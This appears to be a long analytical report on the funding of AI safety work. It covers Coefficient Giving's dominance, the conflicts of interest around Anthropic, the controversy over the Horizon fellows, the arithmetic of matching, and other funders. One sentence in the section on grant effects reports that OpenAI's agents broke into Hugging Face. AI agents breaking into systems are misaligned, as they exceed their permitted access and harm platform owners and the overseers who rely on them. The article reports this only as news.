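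Those involved mostly answered questions about conflicts of interest by saying that nobody would profit personally. Open Philanthropy told Politico that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. RAND said it had reviewed Matheny's position for conflicts and called him a "financially disinterested trustee". Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

These answers reasonably address financial conflicts, but they don't address loyalty. A director is supposed to act in the company's interests and may come to see its rivals and critics as the company does, even without owning shares. Muehlhauser was a director of an AI company while deciding which AI policy groups to recommend for funding, so his conflict was arguably more direct than the one created by Karnofsky's marriage.

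Recusal, or stepping out of a decision because of a conflict of interest, could have reduced the problem. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, as his wife was helping to start a competitor. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a list of grants from which he or Muehlhauser stepped aside, so outsiders can't tell the extent of their recusals. If someone discloses a tie, readers can discount what that person says, but they still don't know who made the decision.

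In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, recorded in October 2025, Moskovitz said the conflict between supporting safety and backing companies that build dangerous capabilities was "super real". He said he talked about it often and didn't feel he had resolved it.

### The Anthropic stake

In 2025 Moskovitz and Cari Tuna gave up personal ownership of their Anthropic shares. Coacci reported in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* that they had moved a $500 million stake into a nonprofit vehicle that would reinvest the returns. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), a spokesperson said they did this to avoid profiting personally but did not name the nonprofit.

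The stake is now worth far more, if the nonprofit still holds it. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, up from about $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September. Depending on when the stake was worth $500 million, it would have been worth roughly $4 billion to $12 billion at the listing price, before adjusting for new shares issued in between.

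The transfer removed the couple's personal profit, but the nonprofit still benefits when Anthropic does well. If the nonprofit held $4 billion of shares, it would lose about $400 million from a law that cut Anthropic's value by a tenth. Even someone who didn't want to get richer might hesitate to support such a law, because the lost money could have paid for vaccines or safety research. Selling the shares and buying a broad mix of investments would remove most of this conflict.

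Moskovitz has distanced himself from Anthropic. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) shares a New York Times report that he had repeatedly expressed concern on social media that the company was moving too fast for society to control. He said he and Tuna had invested in it to promote safety.

### Have the ties changed any grants?

Medical research shows why people worry about funding from companies with an interest in the results. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices and found that those sponsored by manufacturers were about 34% more likely than others to have conclusions that favoured the product.

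AI safety grants from Good Ventures tie researchers to Anthropic less directly than funding from the company itself would, because Anthropic doesn't choose the projects or pay for them. The foundation's founders have also said they want AI companies to be safer even if that slows the companies down. Nobody appears to have checked whether Open Philanthropy's grantees treat Anthropic more gently than other researchers do.

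The complaint that comes closest to showing an effect concerns campaigns to pause AI development. A commenter in *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA* pointed to a claim by the activist Holly Elmore that many institutions in effective altruism avoided funding public campaigns because doing so could reduce their influence with AI companies. That would be a serious loss of independence. But Moskovitz told Stratechery that he didn't support a pause himself, and a funder who thinks a campaign is mistaken would decline to fund it anyway.

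Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This shows that money from Good Ventures doesn't stop a grantee from investigating a leading AI company. An investigation of Anthropic would be a stronger test, because Moskovitz had fallen out with OpenAI's leaders and had no stake in OpenAI comparable to his stake in Anthropic.

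The public evidence shows serious conflicts of interest but no clear case of Open Philanthropy making or rejecting a grant in order to help Anthropic. That doesn't rule out an effect, since a grantmaker may quietly discourage an idea before anyone applies.

### Funded fellows in Congress

These ties became a political problem in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government, ran their programme. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did a House committee and several federal departments.

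Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on future catastrophes would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought licensing advanced AI would protect companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, said fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder had a policy interest.

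Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship didn't pursue particular policies, test applicants' views on AI risk or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Heinrich's office said senior staff supervised its fellow and the senator made the decisions. Open Philanthropy said it had taken no active part in selecting or placing fellows, and that rules on the most powerful models would cost the largest companies most. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had publicly opposed licensing that June, which doesn't fit a simple account in which Anthropic used money to get the rules it wanted.

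The record partly supports the critics on one point. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and didn't expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. The shared-interest criterion falls short of a political test, but it probably affected who thought they should apply.

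Both sides agreed that Congress had too few technology experts. Paying for fellows was an ordinary practice, since federal law allows nonprofits to cover their salaries and other organizations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also fund them. It looked more suspicious in this case because the same donor also paid for many of the outside experts whom the fellows and their bosses might consult.

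### From news story to partisan attack

That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts for President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, demanded documents from RAND in a 2024 letter. He linked the order to a supposed government campaign to censor Americans and called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of OpenAI and Anthropic.

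Similar accusations continued after Donald Trump returned to office. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* again focused on Horizon. The newspaper's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* made a broader claim about Biden's AI policy. Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

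By September 2026, the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). Critics of these attacks said they distracted from the public's own growing concern about AI. The same month, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) argued that supposedly independent groups had backing from people close to Anthropic.

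The main claims vary a great deal in accuracy:

| Claim | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy paid for Horizon's first fellows | True: about $2.9 million |
| It paid for nearly all of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Largely true at first: $55 million in 2019 and $42 million in 2021 |
| It gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risk | The total is about right, but Politico described $10 million of it as biosecurity money |
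| It is the charitable arm of OpenAI and Anthropic | False: it gave money to OpenAI, and its main donor invested in Anthropic |
| AI safety is one billionaire's network | Exaggerated: he supplied around 70% of the philanthropic money in 2024, but companies, governments and other donors also pay |
| Anthropic's allies fund the groups that warn about AI | Depends on whether early investors count as allies |

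The Georgetown center confirmed that Open Philanthropy was its largest donor and said the center had full control over its own research and recommendations. RAND said its rules prevented funders from influencing its results. Grant records can't confirm or refute these claims about independence because they don't show whether funders influenced the work.

Horizon's later funding is harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on American tax filings, lists $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both run donor-advised funds, in which donors put money into an account and recommend where it should go. The filings list the charity that holds the account but not the donor. Horizon may have become much less dependent on Open Philanthropy by then, or the people behind Open Philanthropy may have given the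 money through these funds. Zwetsloot did not tell Politico what share of Horizon's funding came from Open Philanthropy.

Critics of a concentrated field can attack dozens of organisations at once by naming one donor. In AI safety that donor is Moskovitz, who has strong political commitments. He pledged $20 million to help Hillary Clinton in 2016, spent more than $50 million to elect Biden in 2020, and met Biden in February 2024 to discuss AI safety. This history can give a Republican senator a reason to distrust a think tank's funding even without finding a mistake in its research, so some policy groups look for donors closer to their own politics.

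Moskovitz told Stratechery that people wrongly treat effective altruism as a single organisation, when its members argue constantly, including over whether to pause AI. Ben Thompson, the interviewer, replied that giving them all millions still supported the whole group. Moskovitz had already found that a second rich donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, didn't change this perception. Moskovitz wrote in 2024 that after FTX collapsed, outsiders simply saw him as another "adherent of SBF's worldview". A new donor from the same circle can ease a grantee's fear of losing funding, but is unlikely to change the minds of people who distrust the whole circle.

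## 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving and seeks other donors

For most of its first decade, Open Philanthropy worked mainly for Good Ventures. Moskovitz had said he wanted other donors to share the cost and the blame, and in 2025 Open Philanthropy set out to find them. It built a team to work with donors, opened its programmes to outside money and renamed itself Coefficient Giving. It also argued that a dollar from a new donor could do several times as much good as another dollar from Good Ventures.

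### From one donor to many

Good Ventures has no staff. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Cari Tuna said she and Moskovitz had wanted a separate research organisation that other donors could eventually use. For years, Open Philanthropy spent most of its capacity helping the couple give away their fortune within their lifetimes. It reported that by 2024 Good Ventures was close to the yearly spending this goal required, which freed staff to work with other donors.

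The partnerships team, which advises donors for free, grew from 2 people to 10 during 2025. In March it typically advised donors who wanted recommendations for at least $1 million a year, but by October it was inviting anyone who could give $250,000.

Open Philanthropy announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, on 18 November (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The name refers to a coefficient in algebra, which multiplies the term next to it, because the organisation hopes to multiply other people's giving. It also turned its programmes into funds that several donors can contribute to, and AI safety now comes mainly under the Navigating Transformative AI Fund. Donors who prefer to choose their own grants can ask for a list matched to their interests.

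These two ways of giving affect concentration differently. A donor to the AI fund adds money but leaves the choice of grants to the staff who advise Good Ventures, while a donor who works from a list can turn grants down. In October the organisation had said that it usually advised AI safety donors separately, because grantees need visibly different funders. It still offers separate lists for this purpose, but the pooled fund is less work for a busy donor.

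Working with more donors could also make the adviser more cautious. In a March 2026 letter, Alexander Berger wrote that the organisation would be somewhat tempted to avoid risk as it grew and took on more partners, and that he wanted it to keep making bets that look weird. Moskovitz's discomfort had already led it to close several areas in 2024, and a pooled fund has to keep many donors comfortable.

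### How much of the outside money went to AI safety

Donors other than Good Ventures gave more than $100 million through Open Philanthropy in 2024 and more than $200 million in 2025, across all causes. Good Ventures also gave more, so the other donors' share rose only from about 15% to about 20%. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that most of the $7 billion the organisation had given away by September 2026 came from Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune.

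Little of the outside money seems to have gone to AI safety. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025) put outside giving over two years at more than $300 million, mostly for global health. Twelve donors committed over $125 million to the largest pooled fund, which works to reduce lead poisoning. Coefficient does not appear to have published a figure for AI safety alone. The closest figure is the "tens of millions" its staff gave for catastrophic risk work, including work on pandemics, in the year to late 2024.

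Tuna said that most of these partners don't belong to the effective altruism community. Donors from outside that community could help AI safety answer critics who see the field as a single social circle. But the partners she described mostly fund global health, and the 20 or so who give to AI safety may be quite different.

### The case for more funders

In October 2025, before it was renamed Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy gave four reasons why AI safety needed more funders. It said that Good Ventures turns down some excellent grants, many policy groups need funders who suit their politics or country, other people can correct Open Philanthropy's mistakes, and the field has too little money.

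The argument about grants that Good Ventures won't make is sound, and the effects of the 2024 cuts support it. But it was a little out of date when it appeared, because Good Ventures had relaxed some of those limits the day before. The article's example was conservative groups working on AI policy, but a year earlier Open Philanthropy's own staff had said that good proposals from such groups were scarcer than money for them.

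A new donor may not fill these gaps either. Staff had described Good Ventures as one of the most flexible AI donors they advised, and said the others declined most of the staff's recommendations. Restoring funding to an area that Good Ventures has left may therefore take several new donors with different preferences.

Policy groups have a stronger case for new funders, because who funds them can affect their influence. A right-of-centre group in Washington benefits from a donor whom conservatives see as one of their own, and a group working on European law benefits from European money. Reducing Good Ventures' share may not be enough. RAND gets most of its income from the American government, but Ted Cruz still attacked it over a much smaller amount from Open Philanthropy. A think tank that wants to avoid such attacks needs donors who can replace Good Ventures entirely, which takes more money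 than reducing its share from 80% to 50%.

Open Philanthropy could cite its own slow start on technical research as an example of a blind spot. But new donors can correct an adviser's mistakes only if they don't rely on that adviser to find their grants. The article's praise for AISTOF and Longview Philanthropy as independent advisers was a partial concession of this point.

The claim that the field has too little money rests mainly on the 20-to-1 comparison with climate philanthropy, which is a poor guide to how much good another dollar would do because climate change and AI need different things. The organisation's spending in 2025 is better evidence. It made over 200 technical grants that year and raised their total from $46 million to $157 million. Berger wrote that by early 2025 the main obstacles were shortages of funding and talent, not of useful research directions.

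A shortage of money is a reason for any funder to give more, including Good Ventures. In March 2025, Open Philanthropy was still considering whether to advise Good Ventures to spend much faster on AI risk. If Good Ventures had doubled its AI giving, the field would have had more money, but its funding would have become more concentrated.

### The implicit match

The formula for the implicit match comes straight from the limit that a grantee sets on its largest funder.

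Let L be the large funder's gift and D the total from everyone else. If the grantee limits the large funder to a share c of its budget, then

L ≤ c × (L + D)

Collecting the L terms on one side gives L × (1 − c) ≤ c × D, so

L ≤ D × c / (1 − c)

When a grantee already gets the maximum share c of its budget from the large funder, each extra dollar from other donors lets the large funder give c / (1 − c) dollars more.

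| Limit on the large funder | Extra from the large funder per outside $1 | Grantee's total gain |
|---|---|---|
| One third | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| One half | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 80% | $4.00 | $5.00 |

Open Philanthropy's estimate of a match of about $1 for each outside dollar corresponds to a grantee limiting Good Ventures to half of its funding. Grantees that want less than half of their money from Good Ventures have a true match of a little under $1.

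Other donors get the best match by giving to the grantees that depend most on the large funder, and becoming less dependent is expensive for those grantees. An institute that has $1 million from other donors and limits the large funder to 80% of its budget can have a budget of $5 million. If its board lowers the limit to 50%, the large funder can give only $1 million and the budget falls to $2 million. To get back to $5 million, the institute would have to raise another $1.5 million from other donors.

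The match ends once the institute has all the money it can use. For example, an institute might need $3 million, limit the large funder to half of its funding, and be able to count on that funder to fill as much of the gap as the limit allows.

| Others give | Large funder gives | Total | Large funder's response to $1 more from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | $2 million | Gives $1 more |
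| $2 million | $1 million | $3 million | Gives $1 less |

The large funder gives $1 million in both rows, but in the second the limit no longer binds, so an extra gift just saves the large funder money, as with the gap-filling described earlier. If the large funder had decided that $1 million was all the institute deserved, an extra gift wouldn't change its grant in either case. Nor would an extra gift to an organisation it refuses to fund.

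An outside donor can't easily tell which situation applies, because that depends on the grantee's limit, its other income and the large funder's plans. Coefficient is often the only adviser who knows all three. Formal matches are clearer, and Open Philanthropy has occasionally offered one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors.

An implicit match also leaves the grantee just as dependent on Good Ventures. If Good Ventures limits its share of an institute's budget to half and already gives that much, then when a new donor gives $1 and Good Ventures adds $1, the institute still gets half its money from Good Ventures. This is fine for a laboratory that mainly needs researchers, but it doesn't help a policy group that wants to distance itself from Moskovitz.

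### Can outside donors do two to five times better?

Open Philanthropy said it could typically recommend grants to outside donors that were 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. Marginal funding goes to the least cost-effective grants that Good Ventures considers worth making, so the recommended grants could still be less cost-effective than its average AI safety grant.

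The match contributes less to this multiple than it seems to, because Good Ventures would have spent the unlocked money on something else. If a dollar is worth v at the institute and 1 at Good Ventures' next-best grant, and the outside dollar unlocks m dollars, the net value of the outside dollar is

v + m × (v − 1)

| Value per dollar at the institute | No match | $0.50 unlocked | $1 unlocked | $4 unlocked |
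|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 11 |

If an institute is no better than Good Ventures' next-best grant, even a four-to-one match adds nothing to the good an outside donor does. With a one-to-one match, the institute has to do 1.5 to 3 times as much good per dollar as that grant for the outside donor's dollar to do 2 to 5 times as much.

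That is also the range Benjamin Todd gave in 2024 for how much higher the funding bar was for groups without access to Good Ventures. The two figures can't simply be combined, because a group that Good Ventures refuses to fund offers no match. Its grants would have to be worth 2 to 5 per dollar on their own. Under Open Philanthropy's usual assumption about diminishing returns, this would be true of an area with a fifth to a half of its normal funding. Todd thought many excluded groups had access to only about a quarter of the philanthropic money, so the claim is plausible for them.

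If Good Ventures is willing to fund a group and the group doesn't limit how much it accepts, Good Ventures can keep giving until another dollar there does no more good than a dollar spent on its other marginal grants. It is much less plausible that an outside donor could do more good than those grants by giving to such a group.

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the calculation behind its range. Its staff judged both the grants they recommended to other donors and Good Ventures' marginal grants, and they had an interest in attracting those donors. Still, the claim implies that some of the money they were already spending did comparatively little good, which fundraisers rarely volunteer.

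The multiple can also shrink as more money arrives. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, a forum post about a similar situation in global health, quotes Coefficient acknowledging that its gift would make the next dollar to GiveWell's charities less effective. Coefficient thought it would be "perfectly rational" for some other donors to move their money elsewhere.

### SFF's matching pledges

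Jaan Tallinn's fund tried a more explicit version of the match in 2025. Under a matching pledge, Tallinn promises a grantee up to a certain amount but pays only in proportion to what other donors give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives 0.5, 1 and 3 as examples of the rate. A pledge of $300,000 would work like this:

| Tallinn pays per outside $1 | Outside money needed for the full $300,000 | Tallinn's share of the combined money |
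|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $600,000 | One third |
| $1 | $300,000 | One half |
| $3 | $100,000 | Three quarters |

The arithmetic is the same as for the implicit match, but here the funder makes a promise that other donors can see. This was meant to bring in new donors and make grantees more independent.

Applicants could choose to receive some or all of their funding as a pledge. In return, SFF's algorithm ranked them higher, because it counted the good that the outside money would do. Pledges made up more than a quarter of the money recommended in the round, and 29 grantees had pledges they had not yet received any money from. The largest five were:

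| Grantee | Pledge | Share of the grantee's total recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $1,392,000 | 87% |
| PIBBSS | $994,000 | 98% |
| Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour | $928,000 | 82% |
| FAR AI | $719,000 | 78% |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $696,000 | 92% |

For each of these five organisations, the rest was a speculation grant SFF had already approved. They could receive nothing more from the round until they found other donors, so they took a risk in exchange for a higher ranking.

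The ranking boost may overstate the benefit to the field. The field gains when the match attracts a donor new to AI safety, but not when a donor gives MIRI money that would otherwise have gone to another AI safety group. If Coefficient's grants count as outside donations, a grantee could also claim Tallinn's money without finding a new donor.

A donor might also doubt that Tallinn would withhold money from an organisation his evaluators liked, since he could support it again in the next round. If donors expect him to pay anyway, his pledge gives them little reason to contribute.

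### Other donors and advisers

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest for applicants and donors, has rough totals for 2025:

| Funder or adviser | 2025, $ million |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 |
| SFF | 35 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 |
| AISTOF | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 |
| LTFF | 3 |
| Total | 554 |

*Some money may appear in more than one row, and the figures for Longview and SFF include some work on other causes.*

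Coefficient's share is 72%, and the effective number of funders is about 1.8. Both figures are close to the best estimates for 2024, although the lists for the two years cover somewhat different funders. Longview more than doubled its giving in 2025, but Coefficient also grew quickly, so the field became larger without becoming much less concentrated.

Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded Longview Philanthropy in 2018 to advise major donors. Anyone can give to its public Emerging Challenges Fund, which raised $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025. Nearly all of Longview's other money comes from large donors, and those who give over $100,000 can use private funds for AI, digital sentience and nuclear weapons. Longview sends reports on these private funds only to their donors, which allows it to back riskier or confidential projects but makes its grants hard for outsiders to assess.

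Longview had six AI grantmakers at the start of 2026. In 2025 they supported advocacy on American AI policy, research on digital sentience, and ways of building safeguards into computer chips. Good Ventures had not funded work on digital minds until that October, so Longview was filling a gap. Its funding also gave a few people a lot of influence over a small subject. One commenter on Longview's post recommended its AI fund but not its digital sentience fund, which they worried would mostly attract people interested in whether today's AIs are conscious. The fund's manager replied that the long-term future was the main goal, but that broader research and building the field were good ways to serve it.

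Macroscopic Ventures, formerly Polaris Ventures, is a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019. It funds work on AI misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between advanced AI systems, and animal welfare, and it also invests in companies. Its interest in how AI systems interact helps fill a gap in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical proposals.

Schmidt Sciences, funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, mainly supports academic research. Its safety programme made 27 grants worth about $10 million in 2025. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and much of the foundation's other AI work aims to make AI more capable or more useful. University scientists who want no connection with effective altruism may be comfortable taking its money, though some people worried about AI would not be.

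The Future of Life Institute's endowment came mostly from a 2021 cryptocurrency gift by Vitalik Buterin, and the Navigation Fund gives away Jed McCaleb's money. In 2023 the institute organised a public letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, which Moskovitz did not support, so the institute is a plausible funder for campaigns that Good Ventures would turn down. Buterin and McCaleb both made fortunes in cryptocurrency, so a crash in that market could hurt both at once, but neither fortune depends directly on Meta or Anthropic.

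The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies started with several philanthropic partners, has more than $10 million. In 2025 it announced over $5 million for 11 projects, chosen from more than 100 proposals. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran the fund at first. When the institute decided to close, the Frontier Model Forum took over. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum, so an industry body now manages grants for research on its members' products. The remaining money will go to narrow technical projects, which are less likely to embarrass the companies than a broad investigation.

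Governments also fund AI safety, and Britain's Alignment Project is one of the larger examples. Its funding doesn't depend on one family's views or on share prices, although a new government could end it. Public programmes can also rely partly on the same donors, as the National Science Foundation's safety programme did on Open Philanthropy.

### FAR.AI's five funders

FAR.AI, the Berkeley research group that SFF lists as FAR AI, shows what diversification can look like for a grantee. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced commitments made in 2025 and named five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown, and the AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI planned to double its research staff from 15 to more than 30 and start a technical governance team. It said diversified funding would help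 it offer long-term jobs, keep its research independent and survive changes in what funders want.

The announcement included no breakdown by funder, but other records suggest the amounts were very uneven. SFF recommended $919,000, about 3% of the $30 million, mostly as a matching pledge. The AI Safety Fund's 2025 grants averaged about $450,000, and Schmidt Sciences' safety grants about $370,000. If FAR.AI received an average grant from each of those two, the three funders together supplied less than 6% of the total.

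The remaining $28 million or so would have come from Coefficient, the Georgetown center and any supporters the announcement didn't name. Open Philanthropy had long been the center's largest donor, so some of the center's money may have come from Good Ventures too. If Coefficient provided nearly all of the $28 million, FAR.AI's effective number of funders was about 1.1, even though the announcement named five.

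The smaller funders are still useful to FAR.AI because each has already examined its work, and getting a larger grant from an existing supporter is usually easier than getting a first grant from a new funder. Four small supporters could keep a few researchers employed while FAR.AI looked for more money, but they couldn't quickly replace Coefficient.

### Are donors who share an adviser independent?

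Coefficient's clients have separate fortunes, and any of them can decline to fund a grant. If one goes bankrupt or loses interest, the others can continue giving. Having several clients as donors therefore helps protect a grantee against losing its funding, even if they all heard about the grantee from the same person.

Additional donors help applicants less if they all rely on the same adviser, because that adviser may misjudge a good project. Suppose an adviser recognises a good project 70% of the time, and each donor who then hears about it has a 20% chance of funding it. With one adviser and 20 donors, the project has a 69% chance of finding a funder, and more donors could not raise this above 70%. If two advisers judge independently and each advises 10 of the donors, the chance is 86%.

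| Arrangement | Chance that a good project finds a funder |
|---|---|
| 20 donors, one adviser | 69% |
| 1,000 donors, one adviser | 70% |
| 20 donors, two independent advisers | 86% |

Coefficient knows which grants Good Ventures has ruled out, so it can offer those it favors to other donors it advises. This doesn't help projects that Coefficient's own staff consider weak. By Todd's account, those included most agent foundations research in 2024, so more clients for Coefficient would do little for that field.

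Coefficient also has to balance its clients' interests. If a new donor gives $1 million to its AI work, Good Ventures could move $1 million to global health, and AI safety would gain nothing. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy acknowledged this risk and said it didn't yet have clear principles for handling it. It warned donors and agreed to safeguards in specific cases. Tuna is both Coefficient's chair and its main donor, so a cautious client would want such a safeguard in writing.

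Longview has its own grantmakers and clients, so an applicant whom Coefficient has rejected would probably have a better chance there than with another of Coefficient's clients. But Longview isn't completely separate from Coefficient, which provided some of its early operating money and now refers donors to Longview's funds.

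## 2026: spending passes $1 billion and AI company wealth arrives

Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026, about six times its total for 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI have also become possible sources of much larger sums. Anthropic went public on 19 November, and the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, has started making large grants. Together, the two companies' founders, staff and charities have promised or set aside hundreds of billions of dollars but have paid out very little of it so far.

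### Bigger grants and faster decisions

Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to this work in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. If the figures use the same definitions, about $157 million of the 2025 total went to technical research and about $194 million to security and fieldbuilding. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. If the 2026 total is $1 billion, the other eleven months would average about $59 million, so a few large grants can make one month or year look very different from the next.

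Most of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient has ever made for catastrophic risks date from 2026. It gave these examples of its recent AI grants:

| Grantee | Amount | Period | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | Not stated | Alignment research, led by Geoffrey Irving |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million | Two years | AI control and related research |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | Three years | Public data on AI progress and its economics |
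| Jacob Tsimerman's planned institute | $10 million to start | Not stated | Bringing top mathematicians into AI safety |

Epoch AI's renewal averages about $23 million a year over three years. Coefficient had given it less than half of the new total over the previous four years, or under $8.5 million a year. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity as a result.

Coefficient gave two main reasons for hurrying. Its staff think AI that transforms society could arrive within a few years. They also expect a wave of new donors, and a dollar today is worth more to organisations than a dollar in two years because they need time to hire and plan before they can use large sums well. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July conversation with the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich, Alexander Berger added that donors with cash now should fill the most urgent gaps, because fewer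 gaps may remain once other donors arrive.

This plan depends on the other donors contributing. If they don't, Coefficient will have to either keep funding organisations that tripled in size on its advice or let them shrink.

Coefficient has also changed how it approves grants. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, and investigations are shorter. Coefficient approved the Tsimerman grant 12 days after the first conversation, whereas investigations used to take one to three months. It still rejects many good proposals, and its main constraint is staff time.

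The new process gives individual grantmakers more freedom, making them a little like regrantors within one organisation. This could help unusual projects that one grantmaker strongly favours but a committee would have rejected. But the grantmakers still share an employer, a strategy and a main donor, and fewer colleagues now have a chance to catch mistakes. Those mistakes could also be larger, since the Resolution grant alone is two and a half times the total that SFF's evaluators recommended in their 2026 Main Round.

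Rapid growth can leave a grantee more dependent on Coefficient even if no other donor cuts back. An institute that gets $5 million a year from Coefficient and $5 million from other donors gets half its money from Coefficient. If Coefficient triples its grant and the others give the same amount, Coefficient's share rises to 75%.

### How concentrated was funding in 2025 and 2026?

The 2026 digest of AI safety funders that put Coefficient's 2025 share at 72% also estimates what most of them will give in 2026.

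| Funder or adviser | Expected in 2026, $ million | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 1,000 | In line with its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | 350 | Growth from January to June, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | 250 | A guess, from $130 million of grants so far |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 100 | Its own job advertisement |
| SFF | 30 | Middle of its planned range |
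| Lightcone Commons | 20 | Rough estimate |
| Schmidt Sciences | 20 | Rough estimate |
| Manifund | 6 | First half of the year, doubled |
| BlueDot Impact | 4 | Its own plan |
| Total | 1,780 | |

On these numbers, Coefficient's share falls from 72% to 56%, and the effective number of funders rises from 1.8 to 2.6. The digest has no 2026 estimate for AISTOF or LTFF, but if both repeat their 2025 totals, the effective number rises only to 2.7.

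The $400 million figure for Coefficient in 2025 is $49 million higher than Coefficient's own. The digest's compiler added up public grants from two Coefficient funds, one for AI and one for opportunities across catastrophic risks, while Coefficient's $351 million covers only technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Grants for AI policy probably explain much of the difference, and the digest's total may include a few grants that have little to do with AI. Any unpublished grants would be missing from that total, making it lower. Using $351 million instead makes little difference, giving Coefficient a 70% share for 2025 and an effective number of 2.0.

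The 2026 estimate is much less secure. It mixes donors with advisers, counts some money twice when one funder gives through another, and relies on forecasts for nearly everyone. SFF's row is already out of date, because its Main Round alone came to about $64 million, nearly half of it from Moskovitz. Correcting that total barely changes the result, but some other assumptions matter a lot:

| Change to the 2026 estimate | Largest share | Effective number |
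|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 2.6 |
| A fifth of Coefficient's money comes from many small outside donors | 45% | 3.8 |
| Longview's money comes from 20 equal donors | 56% | 2.9 |
| Longview gives only what it had given by June, $177 million | 62% | 2.3 |
| OpenAI Foundation left out | 65% | 2.1 |
| Both of the last two changes | 74% | 1.8 |

The first change is generous, since most of the outside money that Coefficient handled in earlier years seems to have gone to global health. The last row deliberately understates Longview's giving for the year, which will surely include something in the second half. Still, it shows that the whole apparent fall in concentration since 2025 comes from two rough estimates.

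One of those estimates also depends on what counts as AI safety. According to the digest, the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. If model safety gets a quarter of the $250 million and the rest doesn't count, Coefficient's share is 63% and the effective number is 2.2. Funding probably became somewhat less concentrated in 2026, but Coefficient still provided well over half of it.

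### The OpenAI Foundation

When OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, its original nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with a stake of about 26% in the for-profit company and the power to appoint its directors. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring. The nonprofit started 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with $140.2 billion of equity in the company and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, which made it the largest American charity by estimated assets.

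The OpenAI Foundation granted about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or 0.02% of its assets. Its giving has since sped up. According to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news brief from 4 December, the foundation approved $1 billion of commitments in the previous eight months and has paid out several hundred million. The $1 billion is only 0.6% of its assets.

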